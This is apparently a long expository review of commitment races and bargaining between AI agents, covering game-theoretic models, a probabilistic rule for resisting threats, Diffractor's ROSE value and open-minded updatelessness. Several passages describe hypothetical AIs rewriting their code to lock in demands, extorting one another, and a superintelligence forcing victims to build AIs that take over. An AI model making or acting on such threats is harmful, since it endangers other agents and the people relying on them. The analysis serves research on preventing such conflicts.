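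Economists were studying incompatible commitments decades before this, and their results depend heavily on how hard it is to back down. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford 1982) turned Schelling's informal account into a formal game. Two bargainers choose at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and how much to demand. If their demands together exceed what there is to share, each learns how much he would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose. Each then sticks to his demand or gives way, and impasse follows if both stick. To make the model solvable, Crawford mostly assumed that this loss was either zero or too large for anyone to accept.

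Crawford found, roughly, that impasse is most common when commitments are least likely to hold. If the cost of backing down will probably be high, there are usually stable outcomes with compatible demands. If it will probably be low, impasse occurs, and when the probability of a high cost is low enough, every stable outcome carries some risk of impasse. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, reproduces the result in a simpler version of the game and shows that the risk is unavoidable whenever the chance of a high cost is below one half.

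Suppose two bargainers each demand 50, and one considers asking for 60. Each has a 20 percent chance of being unable to back down. If he asks for 60, there is a 16 percent chance that only he is stuck, and he gains 10. There is a 64 percent chance that neither is stuck, and they split the difference, which gains him 5. There is a 4 percent chance that both are stuck, and he loses his 50. In the other 16 percent of cases, only the other bargainer is stuck, and he gains nothing. On average he gains 2.8, so he asks for 60. If each bargainer's chance of being stuck is 80 percent, both are stuck 64 percent of the time, and he expects to lose about 30 by asking for 60. Bargainers in this model restrain themselves when they expect the other side's commitment to hold.

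Dutta also finds a stable outcome with conflict that exists however likely commitments are to hold. If each bargainer has probability *q* of being stuck, each demands a share of (1 + *q*)/2. A *q* of 0.2 gives demands of 60 and impasse 4 percent of the time, and a *q* of 0.8 gives demands of 90 and impasse 64 percent of the time. The lock-in game gives the same figures because a bargainer who finds that he can back down for free faces the same choice as an agent deciding whether to lock in. The agents in the lock-in game randomise, but here each side's uncertainty about whether the other can still back down is enough to produce the same losses.

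In a 2008 paper, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen assume instead that negotiators can attempt a binding commitment at a small cost. Chance alone decides whether the attempt works, in which case the negotiator can't back down, or fails, in which case he has to. When attempts always work, eliminating the strategies that a rational player would never use leaves three outcomes: one side takes everything, the other side does, or there is a high probability of conflict. When attempts work only with some probability *q* below one, a single outcome remains. Both sides demand as much as they can, and impasse occurs with probability *q*², or 81 percent of the time if attempts work nine times in ten.

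Unreliable commitments remove every peaceful outcome because trying to commit is worthwhile even when the other side is trying too. Suppose the other side has tried to commit to taking all 100 units, with a 90 percent chance of success. If I make no attempt, I get nothing when he succeeds and 50 when he fails, or 5 on average. If I also try to commit to taking everything, I get all 100 units in the 9 percent of cases where I succeed and he fails, and 50 in the 1 percent where we both fail, or 9.5 on average. When he succeeds, I get nothing whether or not I tried, so I have no reason to hold back. If *q* = 1, he never fails, so trying would lose me the small fee for no return. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, a later paper that builds on this model, points out that the result applies when negotiators can attempt commitments only before the talks begin.

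Dutta finds the assumption about failure odd, because many things can hold a person to a demand but it is hard to think of a device that forces him to abandon it whatever the other side does. If both sides can back down at little cost, each would still rather the other did. Dutta instead lets the cost of backing down take any value from zero to more than the whole sum at stake, and assumes that both sides learn the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to give way. Asking for more now has a second drawback, because it leaves the other side less to gain by conceding and so makes that side more likely to stick to its own demand. If both sides face the same cost, this is enough to rule out impasse in any stable outcome, however likely a high cost is.

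Commitments may also decay at random while talks continue, as in *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen 2014). In that model, the negotiators start with incompatible demands and wait until one commitment decays, then agree. Faster decay leads to more equal terms.

When an AI rewrites its own code, its commitment is most like a penalty for backing down that is too large to accept, and it need not weaken over time. A standoff between two such AIs could last as long as both exist. Most of the more hopeful results require bargainers who can still choose to concede after seeing each other's positions. This includes Dutta's later model in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, where bargainers agree at once if they won't stay in an arrangement that both would rather renegotiate. As the penalty for conceding becomes very large, they settle on the Kalai solution,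 which keeps the two sides' gains in a fixed proportion. The AIs in Kokotajlo's example, however, have given up the ability to renegotiate.

People in laboratories race much less than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of strangers divided 12 euros in an Ultimatum game. In one version, both players could first commit, simultaneously and irrevocably, to accept no less than some amount. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. Self-interested responders should have committed to 10 euros, and proposers should not have committed at all, since they could do as well or better by waiting to see the responder's demand. Instead, both sides mostly committed to about half. In the late rounds they lost almost no money, while players of the ordinary Ultimatum game still lost some through rejected offers.

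This is good evidence that committing before reading the other party need not end badly when both have the same fair point in mind. Nearly everyone thinks of an even split when two strangers divide twelve euros. The experiment provides little evidence about the case that worries Kokotajlo, in which each side has its own idea of what is fair.

### Why thinking longer may not help

Kokotajlo argues that even an AI clever enough to be dangerous might commit before it is wise enough to foresee the collision and choose a better commitment, because the pressure acts on when it commits. An agent weighs the benefit of learning more against the benefit of influencing others who are already learning about it, and the second benefit makes it commit earlier than it otherwise would. It might later become very wise and still be bound by a promise it made before then.

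He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and a pot of money grows each time one of them passes. Either player can end the game on his turn by taking the larger share. Both would be richer if they kept passing for a long time, but a player who expects the other to end the game next turn does better by ending it now. Reasoning back from the last turn leads a self-interested player to end the game on the first. In a commitment race, passing corresponds to thinking a little longer before committing.

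Thinking more can also weaken an agent directly, by making it better at predicting others. Suppose Bob would have refused anything under 50 on principle. While considering whom he might meet, he works out that a certain kind of Alice will demand 90 whatever policy he adopts. Refusing her would now seem to leave him with nothing instead of 10. If he is a coward, he makes an exception for her, and since she could predict this, she had a reason to become that kind of Alice. A Bob with less computing power would not have thought far enough to consider her, and would have kept his principle.

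Could Bob instead wait until he meets Alice, and then do whatever he would have committed to beforehand if he had thought of it? One commenter proposed this as the advantage of being updateless, and Kokotajlo's answer was that it depends on how much of Bob's present knowledge his imagined earlier self is allowed to keep. If the earlier self knows that people like Alice are common, it commits to giving in and Bob becomes an easy target. If it knows too little, it commits to things that Bob can now see are stupid. (A proposal called open-minded updatelessness tries to handle possibilities that the earlier self never considered.)

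Another suggestion was that agents could refuse to look at each other's commitments. If both drivers in Chicken wear blindfolds, neither gains anything by throwing out the steering wheel, because the other can't see it. Kokotajlo pointed out that refusing to look is itself a kind of commitment, because a blindfolded driver will act on what he believed beforehand, and an opponent who can still see him has to adjust to that.

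Kokotajlo doesn't think winning these races matters more than being strong. Another commenter argued that someone who can do me only a little harm can influence me only a little, so power should count for more than skill at making threats. Kokotajlo mostly agreed, and accepted that on Earth one AI might get so far ahead that bargaining hardly matters. But he thinks agents that can bind themselves would still feel pressure to do so while they are less capable, and he expects that pressure to be strongest where agents that never communicate respond to predictions of one another. He leaves open whether such bargaining happens at all.

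### Kokotajlo's reasons for moderate optimism

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* gives several reasons to doubt that threats and ruinous fights will be rare among AIs just because they are fairly rare among people. An AI can make a devastating promise by altering its own code and prove to others that it has done so, whereas people seldom manage to bind themselves for life. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to tell her parents she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, and he asks what would have happened if she had been able to commit to it. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against than any human, or may not expect to meet other powerful agents who would remember a show of weakness. And people do fight terrible wars, especially where no government can stop them.

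One objection is that an AI gullible enough to rush into commitments would be too gullible to hurt anyone, and he replies only that he hopes this is true.

Kokotajlo has since become more hopeful, though he still ranks the problem among his top priorities. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, replied that only agents who act like idiots in front of a committed opponent get into these races, Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of the word "rational" would probably cope. But he worries that AIs may be narrow consequentialists anyway, either because people build them that way, following most textbook accounts of rationality, or because they pick up the habit early and start racing before they can change.

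Kokotajlo's main reason for hope is that bullying works only when most agents are cowards. In the lock-in game, suppose nobody else locks in a greedy demand, but some agents would rather take nothing than accept less than 50. Locking in 60 then does worse than waiting if more than one agent in six refuses. Locking in 90 does worse if more than four in nine refuse, and once half refuse, no demand above 50 is worth locking in. An agent that understands the problem also has a reason to stop being a coward, so Kokotajlo expects agents to move away from narrow consequentialism. Most would not start as narrow consequentialists anyway, since anything shaped by evolution or human culture is likely to have inherited some resistance to being exploited.

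The calculation assumes that the bullies are still deciding. Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on bargaining between AIs, objects that bullies who committed early won't adjust to what they find. Kokotajlo accepts that refusing such bullies could hurt an agent.

Kokotajlo also thinks that an agent can choose what to think about. It could keep studying cooperation in general while putting off detailed thought about what particular adversaries might commit to, and so become wiser without learning the things that would make it give in. It could also learn from the past, because human cultures have developed oaths and ideas of fairness over a long time that let people with different interests get along. He points out that most people would pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Governments make a milder threat themselves, to jail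 people who don't pay their taxes.

Dai is less confident. He has thought about commitment races on and off since 2009 and believes that he and everyone else got stuck in roughly the same place. He isn't sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He finds it plausible that the answer is just everyone trying to win by being as clever as possible, perhaps with some trading. He also thinks people are bad at resisting threats, so AIs that learn from them or defer to them might be too. And he doubts that exploitation would stay as mild as taxation, because human rulers have to keep their subjects alive and reasonably content, while a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over.

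Kokotajlo accepted part of this. AIs that defer to humans on these questions would be about as good at them as those humans, and he said that this scenario accounts for a good part, possibly most, of his probability of a really nasty conflict. Another large part, possibly larger, comes from people building naive consequentialists, knowingly or not, and releasing them.

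## The view that accepting unfair demands only some of the time removes the race

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that sane agents wouldn't give way to early commitments often enough to make them worthwhile. If someone in an Ultimatum game demands $6 of the $10, and Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair, he accepts slightly less often than five times in six. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so asking for $5 would have earned more. Committing to the demand a year earlier wouldn't have helped, because he accepts every demand for $6 with the same probability.

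Mikhail Samin, who turned this into a general rule for threats in 2024, adds that an agent doesn't have to act on everything it learns. It can know that the other side committed first and still treat the demand like any other. He expects that capable agents will rarely threaten each other and that commitment races will hardly ever happen.

In the lock-in game, suppose an agent that has waited no longer always accepts what the other's demand leaves it. Instead, it accepts a demand for 60 of the 100 units just under five times in six. A's payoffs are then as follows.

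| | B waits | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50 | 33 |
| **A locks in 60** | just under 50 | 0 |

Waiting is now better for A whatever B does, and the same goes for B. A bigger demand also earns just under 50, because an agent that has waited accepts it less often. The result depends on both agents thinking that 50 is fair, and on an agent that has waited keeping to its rule after the other has locked in, even though conceding would give it 40 instead of 33. A consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense would concede, so the argument only works for agents that choose as an updateless agent does.

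### How often to accept

The right probability depends on three numbers, all of them payoffs to the threatener. *F* is what it gets at the fair point, the division that the agent thinks others should have no reason to depart from. *D* is what it gets if the agent meets its demand, and *K* is what it gets in conflict. If the agent accepts with probability *p*, the threatener expects

*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × *K*

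The demand isn't worth making if this is less than *F*, which means that

*p* < (*F* − *K*)/(*D* − *K*)

The agent accepts with a probability just below that ratio. At the ratio itself, the threatener would do equally well with or without the unfair demand, so it would have no reason not to make it. A much lower probability would also deter the threatener, but would cause more conflict whenever a demand came anyway.

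For the demand of $6, *F* is 5, *D* is 6 and *K* is 0, so the acceptance probability is 5/6. For a demand of $9 it is 5/9, so even a lopsided offer is accepted more than half the time. A commenter on Samin's post had suggested a simpler rule, accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. This rule also makes an even split the proposer's best offer, but the responder rejects an offer of $4 six times in ten and an offer of $5 half the time.

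Samin's second example is a game of Chicken with a worse crash than Slantchev's. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −100. Samin takes the fair point to be a coin toss over who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average. If the other driver has committed to driving on, the agent swerves with probability (2 + 100)/(5 + 100), or about 97 percent.

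The extortionist Alice, who demands 40 and loses 20 if she carries out her threat, is a harder case. At the fair point she makes no threat, so *F* is 0, *D* is 40 and *K* is −20. The ratio is 20/60, so the victim pays just under a third of the time.

The three answers differ because conflict hurts the threatener by different amounts. A crash is so bad for the other driver that a 3 percent chance of one cancels out his gain. Alice has much less to lose, so the victim has to refuse two times in three to cancel out hers. If carrying out the threat cost her only 5, the victim could pay one time in nine, and if it cost her 1, about one time in forty. If carrying out the threat costs nothing, the rule is never to pay. A ransomware gang that withholds a key is close to this case, although it spends something on breaking in. If it spends 10 and demands 100, a victim following the rule can pay just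 under one time in ten.

The formula doesn't include the victim's loss. When Alice asks Bob for $1,000 and pressing the button would cost her $500, the ratio is again one third, so two times in three Bob refuses and loses everything he has over a demand for a tenth of it. The ratio would be the same if the button destroyed $1 million.

### Answering someone who has already locked in

The table compares three responses to a demand from an agent that will carry out its threat whatever the answer. The demander's average payoff comes first in each pair, and under the acceptance rule it is slightly less than the figure shown.

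| | Always concede | Acceptance rule | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for 6 of 10 | 6, 4 | 5, 3.3 | 0, 0 |
| Samin's Chicken | 5, −1 | 2, −3.8 | −100, −100 |
| Demand for 40 backed by a threat | 40, −40 | 0, −80 | −20, −100 |

The responder does best by conceding in every row. An agent that follows the rule does worse here, but it gives others no reason to make such demands if they choose their demands by predicting its answer. Always refusing discourages them more strongly, because Alice would lose 20 by threatening someone who never pays and almost nothing by threatening someone who follows the rule. The rule does better than refusal against agents that can no longer change their demands, avoiding nearly all the harm in Chicken but only a fifth of it in the extortion case.

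How much this matters depends on how many threateners commit to a demand before reading the other agent's policy. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a forum post that recommends the rule for everyday use, imagines a responder publishing an acceptance curve. The proposer replies that he has already fixed his offer and wishes the responder luck with the random draw.

Samin's answer is that the responder should randomize anyway. He would treat even a stone with "Threat" written on it this way, as long as its payoffs are known, because responding to the demand and ignoring what is behind it means that fewer stones come your way. Another commenter asked about a boulder rolling towards your car. The commenter argued that you would obviously swerve, which gives other agents a reason to make themselves look like boulders. They might also send a messenger with no authority to negotiate, as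 some companies do with customer service staff. Samin replied that you swerve for a natural boulder, but don't reliably swerve for one that somebody set rolling because they expected you to.

Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an article on a reference site that Yudkowsky wrote for, makes the same distinction. It says that if a robot's program rejects everything below $9, you should offer it $9 at most 55 percent of the time, at least if you believe somebody designed it that way. But you shouldn't turn down a field's harvest because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain. To apply the rule, an agent therefore has to know both the threatener's payoffs and why the thing it faces behaves as it does, and a threatener has good reason to hide the latter.

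### What can go wrong in practice

Suppose the victim believes that carrying out the threat would cost Alice 20, when it would really cost her 5. He pays one time in three, and she gains 10 on average, so threatening him is profitable. An extortionist therefore wants her victims to overestimate what conflict would cost her. Samin advises lowering the probability of paying until you are sure the threat isn't profitable, and conceding nothing to someone whose payoffs you don't know. A target who knows little about the threatener therefore has to go back to refusing every demand.

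The rule also assumes a single offer. If a proposer can try again after a refusal, and the responder judges each offer separately, the proposer can demand $9, then $8, and so on down to $5, averaging about $8.30. The responder could ignore every unfair offer after the first refusal, but then the proposer can demand $9 and, if refused, offer an even split, which still earns him about $7.20 on average. Samin suggests turning down all the early offers, explaining the rule, and deciding at random only on a final offer that nobody can improve afterwards. The commenter who raised the problem objected that people do come back with better offers for honest reasons, such as another deal falling through, and an agent that refuses to reopen talks would miss those trades.

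The other side also has to be able to check that the choice was random. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its writer, before an annual review, told their boss the odds that they would stay in the job: 100 percent with the top rating, 90 percent with an average one, 70 percent with a below-average one and 50 percent if put on an improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll, and didn't take up an offer to use a random number generator with a seed the writer would fix in advance. A commenter warned that in most workplaces this approach would destroy trust for good. Programs that can read each other's code are better placed to check the choice, as long as they can also verify where the random numbers come from.

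In experiments, people reject low offers far more often than the rule requires. In one set of results reported by Arbital, responders accepted an offer of $4 out of $10 in 79 percent of cases, $3 in 45 percent and $1 in 20 percent. A proposer who offered $3 therefore averaged $3.15, when the rule would have left him with almost $5. Arbital suggests that the extra rejections may be sensible when proposers can't tell which responder they have met. Suppose most people accept $3 just often enough to leave the proposer with $4.90 on average. If more than one person in fourteen accepts it 90 percent of the time, he does better by offering everybody $3 than by offering $5, so the rest have to reject $3 more often to make up for the soft ones. The problem goes away if he can read each responder's policy, because then the soft ones no longer give him a reason to make low offers to the others.

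### From a workshop idea to a rule for threats

The idea first appeared, without randomization, in Yudkowsky's (2013) *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Yudkowsky considered two programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Over the four rounds, mutual cooperation gives each program 12 points and mutual defection gives each 8. Yudkowsky took 12 each to be fair. He would refuse a bargain that gave him 9 and the other program 14, since otherwise any program that read his code would offer him only that.

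But the other program might honestly believe that 11 for him and 13 for itself is fair. If he accepts that, he encourages programs to believe whatever suits them, and if he refuses outright, both end up with 8. Yudkowsky proposed settling on something like 10 for him and 11 for the other program. It then gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing with him, so it gains nothing from its different view of fairness. His general principle was to accept an unfair bargain only if it leaves both sides worse off than the fair one would.

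A commenter then suggested accepting the 11–13 split with 80 percent probability. The other program gets 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 points on average, exactly as if it had agreed that 12 each was fair. This is the same as the formula, since (12 − 8)/(13 − 8) is 0.8. Samin credits the comment with nearly getting there, and says that it only lacked the small reduction that makes the other side strictly worse off. (Further down the same thread, someone does suggest that reduction.)

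In the writer Stuart Armstrong's alternative solution, each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. Here that means 11 for Yudkowsky's program and 12 for the other, which improves on the lottery's 10.4 and 12. Its weakness is that neither side's payoff depends on what it says the other deserves. A program that is indifferent to its opponent could name a tiny share for it without reducing its own payoff, and one that could negotiate might threaten to. Some people in the thread preferred Yudkowsky's version because any greedier claim there slightly lowers the claimant's own payoff. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post, later generalised the idea to games in which each player has a set of outcomes that it doesn't regard as exploitation.

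Arbital's article gives the rule in almost its present form. The responder accepts an offer of *q* dollars below $5 with probability (5/(10 − *q*)) raised to the power 1.01. Because the exponent is slightly above 1, the proposer's expected gain from an unfair offer is just below the $5 he would get from an even split, and each extra dollar he demands costs him a little under a cent on average. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* argues that someone who refuses $4 of the $10 in 17 percent of cases is building a reputation for following a sensible algorithm, whereas economists would normally see it as a reputation for useful irrationality.

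Yudkowsky then put the rule into his online novel *planecrash*, where children learn it by dividing twelve sweets. A child offered five accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. The children don't take a refusal as a punishment, because they all know that the others follow the same procedure and that none of them gains by skewing their idea of what is fair. Samin's 2024 post, which he also published as a paper, extended the rule from dividing a sum to Chicken and to threats in general.

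### Where the fair point comes from

The formula needs a value for *F* but does not determine it. Arbital's example of a fair division is the Shapley value, which pays each player the average of what it adds to the group over all the orders in which the players could join. In the Ultimatum game, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds $10, so each player averages $5. If a car is worth $5,000 to its only possible seller and $8,000 to its only possible buyer, each should gain $1,500, which makes the price $6,500. The calculation can also account for effort. If two children earn twelve sweets, and one does three sweets' worth of work while the other does one, compensating them for their work leaves eight sweets to split equally, so the fair division is seven and five.

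The rule would protect any other fair point just as well. Suppose everyone believed that proposers deserve $7. Responders would always accept a demand for $7 and would accept a demand for $8 just under seven times in eight, so proposers wouldn't gain by asking for more. A responder wouldn't gain by claiming to deserve $5 either, because a proposer following the same rule would make sure he got less than $3 on average. Arbital describes fairness as something like a Schelling point, a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to. This explains why agents that already share an idea of fairness would keep it, but not how strangers would come to share one.

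An agent that picks a fair point to suit itself can end up with less than an even split would give it. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why the responder shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of the share offered, which pushes the proposer to offer more than half. The proposer would then offer about $6.67, but the responder would accept only 44 percent of the time and average $3, less than he would get from an even split. He could fix this by always accepting $6.67 and rarely accepting less. That would work very well against a proposer who simply makes the best offer he can given the responder's policy, but against one who also follows the rule it would leave the responder with less than $5.

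Arbital acknowledges that nobody has derived the rule from first principles in any plausible formal system. Dai similarly complained that he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need.

### The ROSE value

Choosing a fair point is harder when one side can hurt the other, because some of the standard solutions reward that ability. One is the CoCo value, which applies to games in which the players can pay each other. Both sides imagine a fight in which each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. They then move to the outcome with the largest total and split the improvement equally. In Alice's case, she would lose 20 in the fight and the victim would lose 100. Avoiding it saves 120, or 60 each, which leaves Alice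 with 40, paid by the victim. If she finds a way to do 200 of harm while still losing only 20 herself, she gets 90.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the forum writer Diffractor objects that the CoCo value gives everyone a reason to invent ever nastier ways to hurt each other as bargaining leverage. The CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies a certain list of reasonable-looking conditions, so Diffractor gives up one of them, that having more options never makes a player worse off. For example, a driver whose car has no steering wheel does well at Chicken, since any sensible opponent swerves. Once he has a steering wheel, the opponent will start asking him to swerve some of the time.

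Diffractor's first replacement was to split the gains starting from a fallback where each side makes its best response to the other. Alice's best response is to leave the button alone, so she gets nothing. But many games, including Chicken, have several such fallbacks that favour different players. A commenter also objected that an updateless agent could adopt "press the button if talks fail" as its policy because having that policy earns it more. If so, a threat from such an agent can't be dismissed on the grounds that the agent wouldn't want to carry it out.

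Later in 2022, Diffractor published the more elaborate ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. A coin toss decides which of two players has the initiative. That player chooses an action, expecting the other to make its best response, and compensates the other just enough to do whatever gives the largest total payoff instead. The second player can then propose the best overall plan, guarantee the first player what it would have got anyway, and keep the rest. Each player's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two results of the toss.

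When Alice has the initiative, pressing the button lowers what she would have to pay the victim by 100, because he now has less to fall back on. It also lowers their combined payoff by 120. She ends up 20 worse off, so she doesn't press it and her ROSE value is zero. If pressing it cost her nothing, the two effects would cancel exactly, however much harm it did, which is what Diffractor means by threat resistance. For games where one player acts and the other can only pay, Diffractor proves that ROSE is the only solution that meets five conditions, including threat resistance. The proof extends to all two-player games only with conditions that Diffractor doesn't find entirely convincing.

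The same reasoning applies when the players have to agree on a deal or fall back on a bad outcome. If two people have settled on terms and then learn that sharks will eat them unless they agree, Diffractor says they should leave the terms alone. The exception is when one side's ability to walk away was limiting what the other could ask for. As a practical test, both players should prefer the deal to tossing a coin over who gets their favourite outcome, as long as the loser could still walk away.

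ROSE is also connected to the acceptance rule. Suppose each player considers the result it would get with the initiative to be fair, and applies the rule to anything else. They end up at a point that is bad for both. If they move from there to the outcome with the highest total and split the gain equally, they get the ROSE value.

Diffractor worries most about threats that depend on what the other player does. Suppose Bob can take an action worth 100 to him and nothing to Alice, or another worth 30 to him and 60 to Alice. Without threats, he takes the first and ROSE gives him all 100. Now suppose Alice invents a way to ruin the first action for him while leaving the second intact. She can now get 60 if she has the initiative and still gets nothing if she doesn't, so her ROSE value rises from 0 to 30. Her value is the same whether she threatens to reduce Bob's payoff by 100 or by 1,000, because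 ROSE limits the benefit of such threats based on what the threatener stands to gain. But threatening still benefits her, and if both players get good at it, the result approaches a coin toss over who wins outright. Diffractor later claimed to have a different solution that provably avoids this problem but still needs a lot of work.

Other weaknesses have little to do with threats. Some bargaining games have several ROSE points, so the players have to bargain over which to use. Diffractor's first extension to more than two players failed on a toy case of a bomb that would destroy a shared house unless somebody put a dollar in it. The method counted the bomb as a player and assigned it less than it could get by exploding, so it exploded. The final version fixes this, but Diffractor hasn't proved that games without payments always have an outcome that fits it. A commenter pointed out that a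 baker with a finished loaf would get one cent for it, because his only other option is to throw it away. He can make a living only if his customers agree on a price before he bakes.

### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

Yudkowsky designed the rule for honest disagreement, so the losses it causes in those cases matter more than the losses it causes against bullies, whom it should in theory deter. Suppose two agents have 100 units to share and each thinks it deserves more than half. In the table, one agent demands what it thinks is fair and the other follows the rule in responding. The last column shows the loss if they use a shared lottery instead.

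| Each thinks it deserves | Chance of agreement | Proposer gets | Responder gets | Lost | Lost with a shared lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 92% | 48 | 44 | 8 | 4 |
| 55 | 82% | 45 | 37 | 18 | 10 |
| 60 | 67% | 40 | 27 | 33 | 20 |
| 75 | 33% | 25 | 8 | 67 | 50 |

With the shared lottery, two agents that each claim 60 would use one side's division 40 percent of the time, the other's 40 percent, and make no deal in the remaining 20 percent. Each then expects 40, which is what the other thinks it deserves. The loss equals the amount by which their claims overlap, and no method that limits each side to what the other thinks it deserves can do better. The lottery requires a source of randomness that both agents trust.

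Kokotajlo's two AIs, A claiming 67 units and B claiming 50, would do much better under the rule than by going to war. If A makes the proposal, B accepts just under three times in four, and on average A gets 50 and B gets 25. If B makes it, A accepts two times in three, and each gets 33 on average. They lose a quarter of the total in the first case and a third in the second, whereas war would have cost them everything.

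These figures assume that when one side refuses, both lose only the gains from a deal. They lose much more if one side will use force to collect what it claims. Suppose Alice believes that the victim owes her 40, and is committed to collecting debts in a way that leaves her 20 worse off and him 100 worse off. He thinks he owes nothing, so he sees this as extortion and pays one time in three. Otherwise, they destroy 120 between them. Their average loss is 80 in a dispute over 40, and it is greater still if enforcement harms her less, because he then has to refuse more often. People readily disagree about baselines, so this case seems more worrying than the division of a surplus, and it gives researchers a reason to look for ways to make failed bargaining less destructive.

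Agents could reduce these losses by adjusting their ideas of fairness to one another, as the children in *planecrash* do when they keep playing until they reject fewer offers. A commenter on Samin's post thought that unless agents adjusted somewhat, the rule could be almost as bad as never giving in, because real situations are much more complicated than splitting ten dollars and leave far more room to disagree. But if an agent revises its view whenever others reject its offers, anyone willing to reject enough of them can change that view. Samin answered that children learning from other children should adjust, while adults dealing with aliens probably shouldn't.

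## The view that agents should delay their commitments or keep them open to revision

The acceptance rule protects an agent only if the agent settles on it, and on an idea of what is fair, before it meets an unfair demand. An agent that does this very early may settle on something foolish. Several writers have therefore proposed ways for an agent to commit later, or to make commitments it can correct after more thought. Each proposal works only if the other side behaves in a particular way.

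### What early and late commitments cost

In Chicken, a driver who drives on only if the other car swerves will never crash, but she will always give way to an opponent who knows her policy. If she binds herself to drive on, she risks crashing into someone who has done the same. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, uses Chicken to describe a trade-off that he thinks no agent can fully escape. An agent that lets its decision depend on a piece of information can respond well to what it learns, but anyone who controls that information can steer the decision. Ignoring the information prevents this, but the agent then acts on whatever it believed beforehand.

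An agent learns something about an opponent just by thinking about him, so after considering commitment races for three seconds, it might decide that further thought is dangerous and commit immediately, without knowing what it has missed.

Soto argues that if an agent learned everything and then chose what to use, an opponent could still influence that choice, because it would depend on everything the agent had learned. An agent can update on some kinds of information and not on others, but he sees no rule for deciding which kinds to use that would suit every agent, whatever its beliefs.

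In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents never need to stay ignorant. They respond to information as their earlier selves would have wanted, so it can't hurt them unless someone accepts a loss to punish them for having it. Another commenter concluded that updateless agents should not get into commitment races. If such an agent learned that the other driver had committed not to swerve, it would still drive on often enough to make him wish he had coordinated, much as the acceptance rule requires. A third doubted that either agent could decide "first", since each agent's program already determines its choice and deliberating only reveals it.

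Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn anything, but it has to decide in advance which information may affect its actions. Agents with different beliefs will decide this differently, and their policies can then conflict, as they do when agents have different ideas of fairness. An agent can also try to commit first. A program that is still running doesn't know its own output, and if it suspects that the other side is roughly simulating it and will give way, it can stop thinking and refuse to give way itself, though it will have thought less. Soto doesn't expect many agents to hold such beliefs, but he worries that an AI might hold them early on, before it knows better.

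He also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. As a Go program improves, it beats humans more easily but not copies of itself, and he thinks bargaining between equally clever agents is like playing the copy. Cleverer agents find more reliable ways to cooperate but also more ways to cheat. The commenters' reply therefore seems to work only if the opponent chooses his policy by predicting the agent's answer and has a similar idea of what coordinating would look like.

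### Revising a commitment after thinking of something new

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, try to make early commitments less dangerous by letting an agent reconsider them only when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never conceived of, not one it had considered and thought unlikely. For example, an AI might commit itself without ever having imagined the idea of fairness that a later bargaining partner holds.

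An updateless agent judges its policies by its prior, the probabilities it started with. When an open-minded updateless agent thinks of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had if it had thought of that possibility at the start. It then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior, as far as its past actions allow. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan.

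The paper's example is a game of Chicken against a predictor that knows the driver's whole policy and moves first. A normal predictor makes its best response to that policy, and a crazy one drives on regardless. The driver loses 10 in a crash and 1 if she swerves while the predictor drives on. She loses nothing if she drives on and the predictor swerves.

| The driver's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor |
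|---|---|---|
| Always drive on | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve if the predictor drives on | −1 | −1 |

If the predictor is crazy with probability *p*, always driving on costs the driver 10*p* on average and giving way costs her 1. She should give way if *p* is above one in ten. (Bob's decision about whether to pay Alice $1,000 turned on the same ratio.)

Suppose the driver has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to driving on, expects the predictor to swerve, and sees it drive on. It then occurs to her that it might be crazy. A closed-minded driver crashes, while an open-minded one asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors from the start and swerves if it is above one in ten.

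The open-minded driver uses only her revised prior and doesn't update on what she has seen. An agent that did update would reason that a normal predictor would have swerved for a driver who was sure to drive on, conclude that this one was crazy, and always swerve. If the open-minded driver thinks she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 5 percent, she drives on into the crash, because she would have lost 0.5 on average with that policy and 1 by giving way. Normal predictors therefore gain nothing by testing her.

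If her revised prior is above one in ten, a normal predictor can see that too. It drives on, she thinks of crazy predictors, and she swerves, losing 1 to a predictor that would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid this kind of exploitation and also do what its revised prior recommends. They define a second version of open-mindedness that keeps the old commitment whenever revising it would leave the agent exploitable. In this game, a driver who follows the second version always drives on. If she thinks half of all predictors are crazy, she expects to lose 5 on average, compared with 1 under the exploitable version. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version.

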